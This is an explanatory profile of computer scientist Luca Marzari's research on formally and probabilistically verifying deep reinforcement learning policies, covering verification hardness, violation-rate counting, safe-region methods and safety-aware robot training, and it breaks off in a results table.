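# Luca Marzari's research on verifying deep reinforcement learning

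## Who is Luca Marzari, and what problem does he work on?

Luca Marzari is a computer scientist who works on verifying neural networks, which means determining what a trained network will do on untested inputs, either by proof or by sampling with a stated margin of error. Most of the networks he studies control machines and are trained with deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), in which a neural network learns to choose actions through trial and error, guided by rewards. Such a network may do well in thousands of trial runs and still fail on a sensor reading that didn't occur in any of them.

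Since April 2026 Marzari has been a postdoctoral researcher at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, in Ezio Bartocci's Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems group. A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software acts on the physical world, such as a robot or a power grid. As of October 2026 TU Wien still lists him in that role, and the Austrian Science Fund pays for the post. Most of his papers carry a University of Verona address because he wrote them there as a student and doctoral candidate.

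### Education and posts

Marzari came to verification from robotics. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of December 2025, he studied for his bachelor's degree in computer science at Verona from 2017 to 2020. He did an internship in Paolo Fiorini's Altair Lab, and Diego Dall'Alba supervised him. His thesis was about a robot that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. He divided this task into elementary actions and applied deep RL to them, and the work became his first paper, at a robotics conference in 2021.

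For his master's degree in computer engineering (2020 to 2022, with full marks and honours), Marzari turned to mapless navigation, where a robot has to reach a goal using its own sensors and no map. He compared training from scratch with a method that reused earlier training and applied curriculum learning, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones. He paid particular attention to safety. He then held a research fellowship on safe deep RL from April to October 2022.

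He began his doctorate that October under Alessandro Farinelli and Ferdinando Cicalese, with the working title "Formal and Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks for safety-critical tasks". His finished thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), broadened the subject by also using verification to support explanations of a network's decisions. It draws on 19 listed papers and reproduces some of them in full. He graduated cum laude in March 2026.

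During his doctorate, Marzari made two research visits, to Changliu Liu's Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from July 2023 to February 2024, and to Francesco Leofante at Imperial College London's Centre for Explainable AI in February 2026. Before becoming Marzari's host, Bartocci sat on his thesis examination committee with Nils Jansen. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts the field's methods by the strength of their guarantees and by whether they examine one decision or a whole sequence of them.

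### Collaborators

Farinelli co-authored 15 of the 18 journal and conference papers in Marzari's December 2025 CV. He heads the Verona laboratory (ISLa) where Marzari learned mapless navigation, and he led the projects behind both of Marzari's research fellowships. He also supervised the doctorates of Davide Corsi and Enrico Marchesini, so many of Marzari's professional connections come through him.

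Cicalese co-wrote seven of the 18 papers, mostly the theoretical ones, which prove how hard a verification problem is or how far one can trust an answer based on samples. In his acknowledgements, Marzari thanks both advisers for hours at the blackboard working on ideas that became a big part of the thesis.

Corsi was verifying deep RL networks at Verona before Marzari started, and published his first paper on the subject in 2021. He and Marzari contributed equally to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), a paper written with other colleagues that began Marzari's main line of theoretical work. Corsi has been a postdoctoral researcher with Roy Fox at the University of California, Irvine, since January 2024.

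Corsi had earlier visited Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which led to Marzari's only paper with Katz, a 2023 study of robot navigation. Katz was also the lead author of Reluplex, an early and influential verifier, and Marzari's papers cite that work for the basic hardness result explained below.

Marchesini contributed expertise in reinforcement learning. Marzari credits him with guiding the first year of the doctorate, and they share seven of the 18 papers. Two other co-authors, Christopher Amato of Northeastern University and Priya Donti of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), each supervised Marchesini when he was a postdoctoral researcher.

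Marchesini's home page places him at MIT with Donti, and the 2026 survey also gives MIT as his affiliation, while IE University in Spain lists him as staff. But the most direct evidence of where he works now suggests that he has returned to Verona or is about to. On 26 May 2026 he posted *PhD and Postdoctoral Openings in Reinforcement Learning at the University of Verona* (Marchesini, 2026), in which he uses a Verona e-mail address and recruits for a new research group there, funded by his own starting grant.

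At Carnegie Mellon, Marzari worked with Liu on tools and training methods. He contributed to ModelVerification.jl, a software toolbox that gathers many verification methods, and wrote a paper with Liu, Donti and Marchesini on retraining policies in situations where they have misbehaved. His work on explainability began with Leofante. They study counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the input that would have changed a model's decision, and whether these explanations stay valid after the model is retrained. The four joint papers listed on his CV, one of them a workshop paper, all predate his London visit.

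### Publications and funding

Of the 18 papers, 11 appeared in artificial intelligence venues, including the AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI and AAMAS conferences and the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*. Four appeared in robotics venues, including the ICRA and IROS conferences, two at the formal methods conferences CAV and TACAS, and one at a symposium on applied computing. This spread fits the work, which includes both verification theory and applications in robotics.

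On 18 December 2025, Marzari reported 23 articles, 289 citations and an h-index of 9 (nine articles with at least nine citations each) on Google Scholar. Scopus, a more selective index, listed 17 articles, 126 citations and an h-index of 8. These figures exclude three papers that have appeared since: the survey, a second IJCAI paper on networks with memory, and a journal version of the retraining work.

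In May 2026 the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) awarded Marzari an ESPRIT fellowship for PROVE-IT, a project on verifying and explaining decisions that an agent makes in sequence. Marzari's project page lists the funding as €349,732 over three years, with Marzari as principal investigator, Bartocci as mentor, and Marchesini, Liu and Leofante as collaborators.

TU Wien's entry for the project, *PRObalistic Verification and Counterfactual Explanations for Iterative Decision-Making Tasks* (the university's spelling), dates it from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2029. It lists Bartocci as project leader and Marzari as subproject leader. The difference is probably administrative, because TU Wien also records the award under Marzari's name, dated 6 May 2026.

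### The yes/no question

An example from the survey illustrates the problem behind all this work. A wheeled robot has an obstacle directly in front of it. Its policy, the trained network that maps observations to actions, receives distance readings from a laser scanner and information about the goal. It returns three scores: y₀ for going forward, y₁ for turning left and y₂ for turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

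Plainly the robot should not go forward here. To turn that into something a computer can check, Marzari and colleagues write a safety property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. They start from the reading x̂ that the robot would get in this situation with perfect sensors. Real sensors are noisy, so the set X contains every input in which each value differs from the ideal one by at most some small amount ε:

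X = { x : |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

The condition is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which means at least one of the turns must score higher than going forward. The policy satisfies the property if and only if the condition holds for every input in X.

Formal verification either proves that the property holds throughout X or finds an input that breaks it. Most tools search for a failure, which here is an input in X for which y₀ is at least as large as both other scores. The answer SAT, for "satisfiable", therefore means that the tool found such an input, so the policy is unsafe, and the tool returns the input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no counterexample exists.

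Testing cannot establish an UNSAT answer, because X contains far more points than anyone could try, and an untried point could break the property. A verifier is called "sound" if it never reports that a property holds when some input breaks it. A test that declares the robot safe after a million harmless samples is therefore not sound, though it may still be useful.

A sound verifier may often give no answer. Many verifiers work by reachability: they push the whole set X through the network layer by layer and compute a range that is certain to contain every possible score. If the forward score always stays below 0.4 and the left score always stays above 0.6, this proves that the robot will never go forward. Suppose instead that the ranges are 0.1 to 0.7 for forward and 0.5 to 0.9 for left. They may overlap only because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so a sound verifier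 cannot give a verdict yet. The usual remedy is to split X into smaller pieces, which have tighter ranges, and try each piece again. A sound verifier that always reaches a verdict eventually is also called complete.

An UNSAT answer also covers only what the property describes. In this example, it guarantees that the robot will not choose to go forward at this moment. Checking whether a left turn would bring it up against a wall three moves later is a separate and harder problem, because the policy's actions determine what it observes next.

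### Why the question is hard

Even for a single decision, the yes/no question is NP-complete. This is because most of these networks contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network of two inputs and one output. The input (1, 0) gives the two hidden nodes the values 5 and −1. The ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and the last weighted sum comes to −5. If the safety property requires an output of at least zero for all inputs between 0 and 1, this one input shows that the network violates it.

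Finding a counterexample is easy in such a small network, but ReLUs make it hard in a large one. If we fix which ReLUs pass their value on and which return zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and standard methods can solve the problem quickly. But each ReLU can be in either state, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to check one at a time.

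A problem with many cases can still be easy, because a clever method might skip nearly all of them. Evidence that no method can always do so comes from Katz and colleagues, who showed how to turn any formula from 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic, into a network. In 3-SAT, each formula is made of clauses with three terms each, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that solves all such formulas efficiently.

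Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let the variables be the network's inputs. For a clause with terms a, b and c, one ReLU is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. A negated variable enters as 1 minus its value. A final node adds up the results for all m clauses. Some input brings that sum to m exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. An input could try to cheat with a value such as 0.5, so Katz and colleagues add further ReLUs that exclude anything not very close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula too, and through it on the thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems that computer scientists have already tied to 3-SAT.

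That argument shows that the problem is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. To be NP-complete, it must also belong to NP, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but this is quick only if the counterexample has a short description, and a real number can have endlessly many digits. The original argument lacked a bound on how long that description has to be, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied it. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), had already shown that the problem remains hard when the network has just one layer and the property is simple, so choosing a smaller design does not avoid the difficulty in general.

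NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verification is often easier in practice. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks at a time when dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Later tools have gone further, but they all still take exponential time in the worst case, which leads Marzari to use methods that give up certainty for a stated probability.

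His other reason for going beyond the standard question, besides computing time, is that the answer doesn't show how many inputs are unsafe. Even a perfect verifier would return SAT both for a policy that drives at the obstacle on a single reading in X and for one that does so on nine readings out of ten. In 2023 Marzari, Corsi, Cicalese and Farinelli proposed counting the unsafe inputs instead.

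## How does he measure how unsafe a trained network is?

Marzari compares networks that fail the yes/no check by their violation rate, the share of the inputs covered by a safety property for which the network breaks that property. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli were already computing this rate in 2021 with a tool named ProVe. In 2023, Marzari and his co-authors studied counting the violating inputs as a separate problem, established how hard it is, and looked for an approximation with a guarantee.

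### Counting every violation

X is the set of inputs that the property covers, and Γ is the set of those that violate it. #DNN-Verification is the problem of computing |Γ|, the number of inputs in Γ, and the violation rate is |Γ| / |X|. A continuous range contains infinitely many points, so Marzari and colleagues round inputs to a fixed number of decimals, which makes |X| and |Γ| finite.

Their hardness proof reuses the networks that Katz and colleagues built from 3-SAT formulas. If each input is either 0 or 1, every assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula matches exactly one input that brings the network's sum to m, and vice versa. If those inputs are treated as the violations, counting violations is the same as counting satisfying assignments. That task is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly.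 The one-to-one match matters because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete.

An exact count is still possible for small networks. The algorithm runs an ordinary verifier on each region to search for a violation. If there is none, the region's violation rate is 0%. Otherwise, the algorithm runs the verifier again to search for a safe input, and if there is none, the rate is 100%. If the region contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half.

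The toy network from the previous section should output at least zero, but it outputs −5 for the input (1, 0). Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and are rounded to two decimals, so there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The first run on the whole square returns SAT because (1, 0) is a violation. The second also returns SAT, because some inputs give an output of at least zero, so the algorithm splits the square and keeps splitting until each piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The unsafe pieces contain 8,951 points and the safe ones 1,250, which gives a violation rate of 87.7%.

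Every one of those verifier runs is an NP-complete problem, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

### Estimating the rate with CountingProVe

CountingProVe avoids most of that work by following one half at random and scaling up the result. A single run goes like this:

1. Sample the region for violations and cut it at their median along one input, so that about half of the violations found lie on each side.
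2. Toss a fair coin, keep one side and discard the other.
3. After s such cuts, count the violations in the small region that remains, using an exact method.
4. Multiply the count by 2ˢ, divide by |X|, and reduce the result by a factor of 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number.

For example, if 10 violations remain after three cuts, the estimated total before the reduction is 80. The algorithm makes t runs and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

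Wherever a cut falls, a violation survives the coin toss with probability 1/2, so it survives s cuts with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2ˢ cancels this exactly. If V is the true rate, the estimate therefore averages V before the reduction and 2^(−β)V after it. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Since V is 2^β times the average, one run overestimates V with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t independent runs is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. This limit holds wherever the cuts fall, though badly placed cuts make the bound looser.

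The same procedure gives an upper bound by counting safe inputs and subtracting their share from 100%. Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence in the resulting interval, but each bound can fail with probability 0.8%, so the argument supports about 98.4% confidence that both hold.

A larger β shortens the computation but widens the interval. On a network with a true rate of 55.22%, β = 1.5 and t = 5 took 32 seconds and gave slightly better confidence than the main setting. But the factor 2^(−1.5) reduces every estimate by 65%, and the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the interval ran from 54.13% to 57.5%, and the computation took 34 minutes.

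| Network | Exact count | Time | CountingProVe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 5 inputs | none | stopped at 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| 10 inputs | none | stopped at 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | none | stopped at 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

The last row comes from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, which has 45 networks with five inputs each. The property requires that when an intruder is distant and much slower than the network's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which in ACAS Xu marks the worst option. For network 2.7, an ordinary verifier found a counterexample in about 8 seconds, and CountingProVe showed that at least 2.35% of the inputs are violations. The ordinary verifier was more informative for network 3.3, where it proved the property in 74 seconds,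 while CountingProVe could only place the violation rate between 0% and 2.54%.

If only the rate is needed, however, random sampling is much faster. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) also tested each ACAS Xu network on a million random inputs. For network 2.7, this took half a second and gave a violation rate of 2.65%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the error of such an estimate to about 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence, which is far tighter than CountingProVe's interval after four hours. The counting problem and the proof of its hardness will probably be of more lasting value than the CountingProVe algorithm.

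### Locating the safe regions

Testing a million random inputs does not map where the violations are, which one needs to know to retrain a network or keep a robot safe. Marzari and colleagues call the task of listing all the safe regions, or all the unsafe ones, AllDNN-Verification. It is #P-hard, since adding up the sizes of the regions in the full list would give the count.

Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, adds to the network an output node whose value is negative when the property fails. In the robot example, this node could compute max(y₁, y₂) − y₀. The method samples n inputs from a region and finds the node's smallest and largest values. It labels the region safe if no value is negative and unsafe if all are. Otherwise, it splits the region where the split best separates safe samples from violations, and repeats. Pieces that are still mixed when they reach a minimum size, set by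 ε, are left out of the safe set.

This is the reachability scheme of the previous section, with a sampled range in place of a computed one. A computed range may be too wide, which costs extra splitting. A sampled range may be too narrow, which can make the verdict wrong. A formula published by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1942 limits how wrong. Suppose that less than a share R of a region is safe. The chance that n random samples all turn out safe is then below Rⁿ. So n safe samples justify the statement that at least a share R is safe, with confidence

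1 − Rⁿ.

Marzari and colleagues use R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, for which Rⁿ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even over 10,000 regions, the chances of error add up to about 0.02%, well below the 0.1% they allow. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or shape, so the number of samples per region doesn't grow with the network.

ε-ProVe is much faster than the exact method. On a two-input network, it found 335 safe regions covering 78.50% of the input space in 0.4 seconds, while the exact method took 234 minutes to find 79.1%. On a navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took a minute and found 64.72% of the input space safe, compared with a sampled estimate of 67.59%. All the ACAS Xu runs finished within half a minute.

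A "safe" label here allows up to 0.5% of a region to be unsafe. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 regions returned for one small network and found violations in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. Both rates are far below the limit, but a sound verifier would have rejected both regions.

There is also a guarantee on coverage, meaning how much of the safe set ε-ProVe finds. If the safe set divides into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, the method recovers at least

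((k − 2)/k)^d

of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10 that is 64% with two inputs and 33% with five. The theorem has a further condition, R > 1 − ε^d, and it bites. With R = 99.5% and five inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε must be above 0.34. Three times that is more than the whole range, so k cannot reach 3 and the formula guarantees nothing. The good coverage on ACAS Xu is therefore an experimental finding, which the theorem does not explain.

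### Fewer and larger boxes

ε-ProVe often produces thousands of small regions, which take up memory and are hard for a person to read. RF-ProVe tackles this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees each grown on a different random part of the data. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe the target as a preimage, the set of inputs that lead a network to a given kind of output.

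RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running them through the network and grows many shallow trees on them. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and the method collects those that contain only inputs with the wanted output. A box with few samples may meet this condition by luck, so the method tests it with about 1,380 fresh samples and discards it if one fails. Wilks's formula gives this number for R = 99.5% and 99.9% confidence. Boxes that already hold enough samples skip the test. On a moon-landing task, testing reduced the error from 3.54% to 0.3% and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

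The main alternative is PREMAP, a sound method from the University of Oxford and the University of Illinois. Marzari and colleagues compared the two, along with ε-ProVe and an exact method, on three control tasks and VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. They set a coverage target of 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin, in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, and 75% for the others. "Error" is the share of the returned set that does not belong in it.

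| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
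| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's clearest success is on Dubinsrejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target and did so with far fewer pieces. ε-ProVe was faster on Cartpole and Lunarlander.

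PREMAP has zeros in the error column because every input inside one of its pieces provably has the wanted output. It uses samples to decide where to split and to estimate coverage. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their method as exact and say that sampling methods give statistical guarantees. In their own experiments, they set a coverage target of 75% for Dubinsrejoin, which PREMAP met with 677 pieces in 590 seconds. They also capped it at 1,000 iterations, and a similar cap may be why it stopped at 1,002 pieces in the comparison with RF-ProVe.

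The table leaves out PREMAP2, a faster successor to PREMAP. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that PREMAP2 covers 96.4% of the VCAS preimage in 0.80 seconds. The hardware differs, but giving up soundness seems to offer little further speed on that benchmark. On Dubinsrejoin, however, PREMAP2 covered only 46.5% in ten minutes, on a narrower input range, although its splitting strategy may not suit the task.

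RF-ProVe's theory is also weaker than its results. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, and over 136 boxes the permitted chances of error add up to 13.6%. Fixing this would take few extra samples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes. The proof also adds up the boxes' volumes as if they never overlapped, but they may. Two boxes could share a large safe core while each has its own unsafe sliver, so that the unsafe share of the combined region is nearly double that of either box. The 0.5% limit therefore applies to each box, but not necessarily to the whole set. The theorem on coverage would require more than a billion training samples for Cartpole at the tree depth used, but only 20,000 were used. Support for the method currently comes from the measured errors and coverage, which are good evidence for these benchmarks.

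### Sampling inside a verifier

PT-LiRPA instead uses sampling to help a conventional verifier reach a verdict. Many verifiers use linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU that could be either active or inactive with two straight lines that enclose its output. The lines fit less closely when the estimated range of inputs to the ReLU is wider, and worst-case calculations make that range too wide. In one toy network, the true output lies between −33 and 18.89, while simple interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32.

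Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate the ranges from samples instead. The lines then fit more closely and the verifier can settle more cases, but its conclusions hold with high confidence rather than certainty. At 99% confidence or more, the method, PT-LiRPA, certified image classifiers against input changes up to 3.31 times as large as one earlier probabilistic method could, and up to 2.26 times as large as another.

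Wilks's formula limits how many inputs fall outside a sampled range, but not how far outside they fall, and one extreme value at an early node could distort everything computed from it. Marzari and colleagues therefore add bounds from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

A violation rate counts a near miss and a head-on collision equally. In work presented at the ECAI conference in 2025, Marzari, Isabella Mastroeni and Farinelli arrange unsafe outputs in a hierarchy of safety levels, so that a verifier can rank violations by severity.

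### Volume and frequency

All these percentages measure the unsafe share of a set of possible inputs by volume, so every part of the set counts equally. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the violation rate can also serve as the probability of an unsafe action. That is correct if inputs arrive uniformly at random, but a robot's inputs do not, because, as they point out in the 2026 survey, a policy affects which states the robot encounters. A robot might pass through an unsafe 0.5% of the input space every time it approaches a certain doorway, and never enter an unsafe region forty times that size. The rate can fairly compare two networks on the same property, but it does not predict how often either will crash.

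One remedy is to weight the inputs by how likely they are. Björklund and colleagues' PREMAP2 does this with weights the user supplies. It works less well when the likely inputs occupy a small part of the space, because few uniform samples then fall among them. When they weighted an income-prediction network's inputs to resemble a real population, every 100 weighted samples gave about as much information as 4 to 7 unweighted ones.

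Wilks's formula holds for any distribution the samples come from, so one could also sample the inputs that a robot meets in operation and bound how often it fails under those conditions. Retraining the policy would invalidate the bound, because the new policy would take the robot into different states.

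## How has verification been used to choose, train and correct robot policies?

Most of Marzari's work on robots uses mapless navigation with the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The policy learns in simulation, where collisions do no damage. Marzari and his co-authors first used verification after training, to choose a policy, then during training, and most recently while the robot is running.

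### Choosing among trained policies

Researchers can train many policies and use a verifier to discard those that fail. Amir, Corsi and colleagues did this with 780 navigation policies, 260 from each of three training algorithms, in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022). Marzari was the fourth of seven authors and Katz the last. The researchers kept only policies with a success rate of at least 96%, so the trial results gave little reason to prefer one policy to another.

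Each policy reads seven distance sensors spaced 30° apart and chooses between driving 5 cm forward and turning 30° to the left or right. Amir and colleagues checked six properties. Three forbid driving forward when the robot has room to turn and an obstacle is straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three forbid turning on the spot endlessly, either by alternating between right and left or by always turning the same way.

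A deterministic policy that returns to the same sensor readings will repeat the same loop forever. Checking for loops requires following the policy over several steps, and Amir and colleagues made this manageable by having the robot turn by exactly the angle between two neighbouring sensors. After a right turn, each sensor reads what its neighbour on the right read before, and only one reading is new. This let them link two copies of the network to test for the alternating loop, and 12 copies to test for a full circle.

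The verifier, Marabou, showed that 752 of the 780 policies could collide and that 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that passed were both trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. One of them drives forward when an obstacle ahead is just over 0.42 m away, while the other needs 0.88 m, so the first should find shorter routes. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical TurtleBot3 that policies the verifier had flagged were flawed.

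A faster way to look for failures is a gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most raises the score of the wrong action. In 2,340 checks of the collision properties, the attack found 1,421 violations and the verifier found 2,126. The verifier returned UNSAT for the other 214, which proves that no violation exists, something an attack cannot do. A stronger attack might find more violations, since Amir and colleagues ran only 40 steps from one starting point, the centre of the input set.

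However, the UNSAT answers don't rule out every violation. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so for a fair comparison Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forbidden action won by a set margin. For collisions, this margin was larger than the winner's lead in three quarters of the decisions they sampled. The robot takes the highest-scoring action however small its lead, so the two surviving policies could still collide on inputs where "forward" wins narrowly.

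Filtering should work better if training already discourages bad behaviour. Corsi, Marzari and Ameya Pore, who contributed equally, and their colleagues tested this in simulation in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023). Their policy steers the camera tip of an endoscope through the colon. It receives the camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values, in which a bright edge means the wall is close. Each of four properties forbids steering towards a bright edge.

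Corsi and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a constrained version. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. Each time step in contact with the wall added 1 to this total, and the limit was 500. They ran verification on the 300 best policies from each method. Both methods reached the end of every colon model, but only three policies satisfied all four properties, all of them trained with the constrained version.

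The safety proof for these three policies treats a square as dark up to a brightness of 0.6 and as bright from 0.8. It therefore does not cover images with values in between, although Corsi and colleagues call the policies entirely safe. For one of the ordinary policies, changing a single square by 0.18 was enough to turn a safe action into an unsafe one. Corsi and colleagues did not test a physical endoscope.

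### Penalising violations during training

When only three policies in 300 pass, or two in 780, it makes sense to use information about violations earlier. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, subtract a penalty for violations from the reward. Marchesini and Marzari contributed equally. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ],

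where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and Z is the penalty.

The usual cost signal is 1 when the robot collides and 0 otherwise. It gives no information about similar situations nearby, so the agent has to collide many times before it learns which ones are dangerous. The violation penalty can apply before a collision. When the robot enters a situation that a safety property covers, such as an obstacle close ahead, the algorithm samples inputs from that property and sets the penalty to the fraction of them on which the policy violates it. A policy that would drive forward on 80% of those inputs gets a penalty of 0.8.

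Sampling is a much faster way to estimate a policy's violation rate than formal verification. On ten test policies, a formal tool took an average of 2 minutes 37 seconds and gave a mean violation rate of 76.5%, while a hundred samples gave 76.0% in about 0.05 seconds.

Marchesini and colleagues trained policies among fixed or moving obstacles and tested them in a new arena. With the violation penalty, the robot averaged 7.7 goals and 17.9 collisions. A penalty based on the cost signal gave 6.4 goals and 25.5 collisions, and constrained PPO gave 2.5 goals and 18.2 collisions. With PPO and no safety term, the robot reached 10 goals but had 52 collisions. The team also ran trained policies on a TurtleBot3 and filmed the tests.

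Marchesini and colleagues then formally verified the finished policies on three properties. Compared with the cost penalty, the violation penalty reduced the average violation rate by 8% with fixed obstacles and by 30% with moving ones. No method brought the rate to zero, so these policies provably still make unsafe choices. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to provide guarantees with this kind of training.

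Their main properties also had to be written by hand, and a short list misses many dangerous situations. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) therefore generate properties during training with a method called CROP, described in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Whenever the robot collides, CROP takes the sensor readings from the step before, puts a small interval around each one, and forbids the action the robot took. If the list already contains a similar property, CROP merges the two by widening the intervals to cover both. Marzari and Marchesini again contributed equally to the paper.

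CROP empties its list at the start of each episode, so the penalty applies only after the robot collides again. CROP therefore gives less early warning than hand-written properties, but it covers situations that nobody thought to write down.

Marzari and colleagues compared four methods by formally verifying the resulting policies on five hand-written properties and by counting goals and collisions in an arena not used in training. The violation rates below are scaled so that those of the cost penalty equal 100.

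| Training method | Violation rate, fixed obstacles | Violation rate, moving obstacles | Goals in new arena | Collisions in new arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost penalty | 100 | 100 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Constrained PPO | 86 | 94 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Penalty from hand-written properties | 73 | 84 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Penalty from CROP | 67 | 76 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

CROP did best on every measure, though its lead over the cost penalty in the new arena is small compared with the variation between runs. Policies trained with hand-written properties (third row) had the second-lowest violation rates but collided about 35 times as often as those trained with the cost penalty.

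Marzari and colleagues write that a lower violation value translates directly into fewer collisions, but these figures contradict that. Verification covered only five situations, and a violation rate does not measure how often the robot meets the unsafe inputs. A robot that gets stuck inside a simulated obstacle may also keep adding to the collision count.

Marzari and colleagues also used a real TurtleBot3 to compare CROP with the hand-written properties in selected difficult situations. An extended version of the work appeared in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2025.

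### Restarting where the policy failed

Past violations can also determine where an agent starts its training episodes. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) store a small box of inputs around each state that led to a violation, and merge similar boxes. At the start of an episode, the simulator places the agent in one of these boxes with probability ε, and otherwise in a random state. This probability falls during training. A journal version followed in 2026.

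Marzari and colleagues prove a theorem that builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. TRPO estimates the return of a new policy from data gathered with the old one, with an error of at most

4α²γk / (1 − γ)².

α limits how far the two policies differ, and k is the largest amount by which one action can be better or worse than the policy's average. ε-retrain replaces k with (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the same quantity for episodes that start in the stored boxes. Since k′ is no larger than k, the new bound is at least as tight as the original.

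The theorem concerns reward, not safety. It covers the average return over ordinary and restarted episodes together, so the return from ordinary starts could still fall. Marzari and colleagues note that the underlying theory doesn't hold for most practical deep RL algorithms, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

They carried out 1,600 training runs, 50 for each method on each of four tasks. Two tasks involve simulated running robots with a speed limit, one a power grid and one mapless navigation. For the constrained versions of PPO and TRPO, they report the share of training steps in which the agent broke its constraint:

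| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (running) | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
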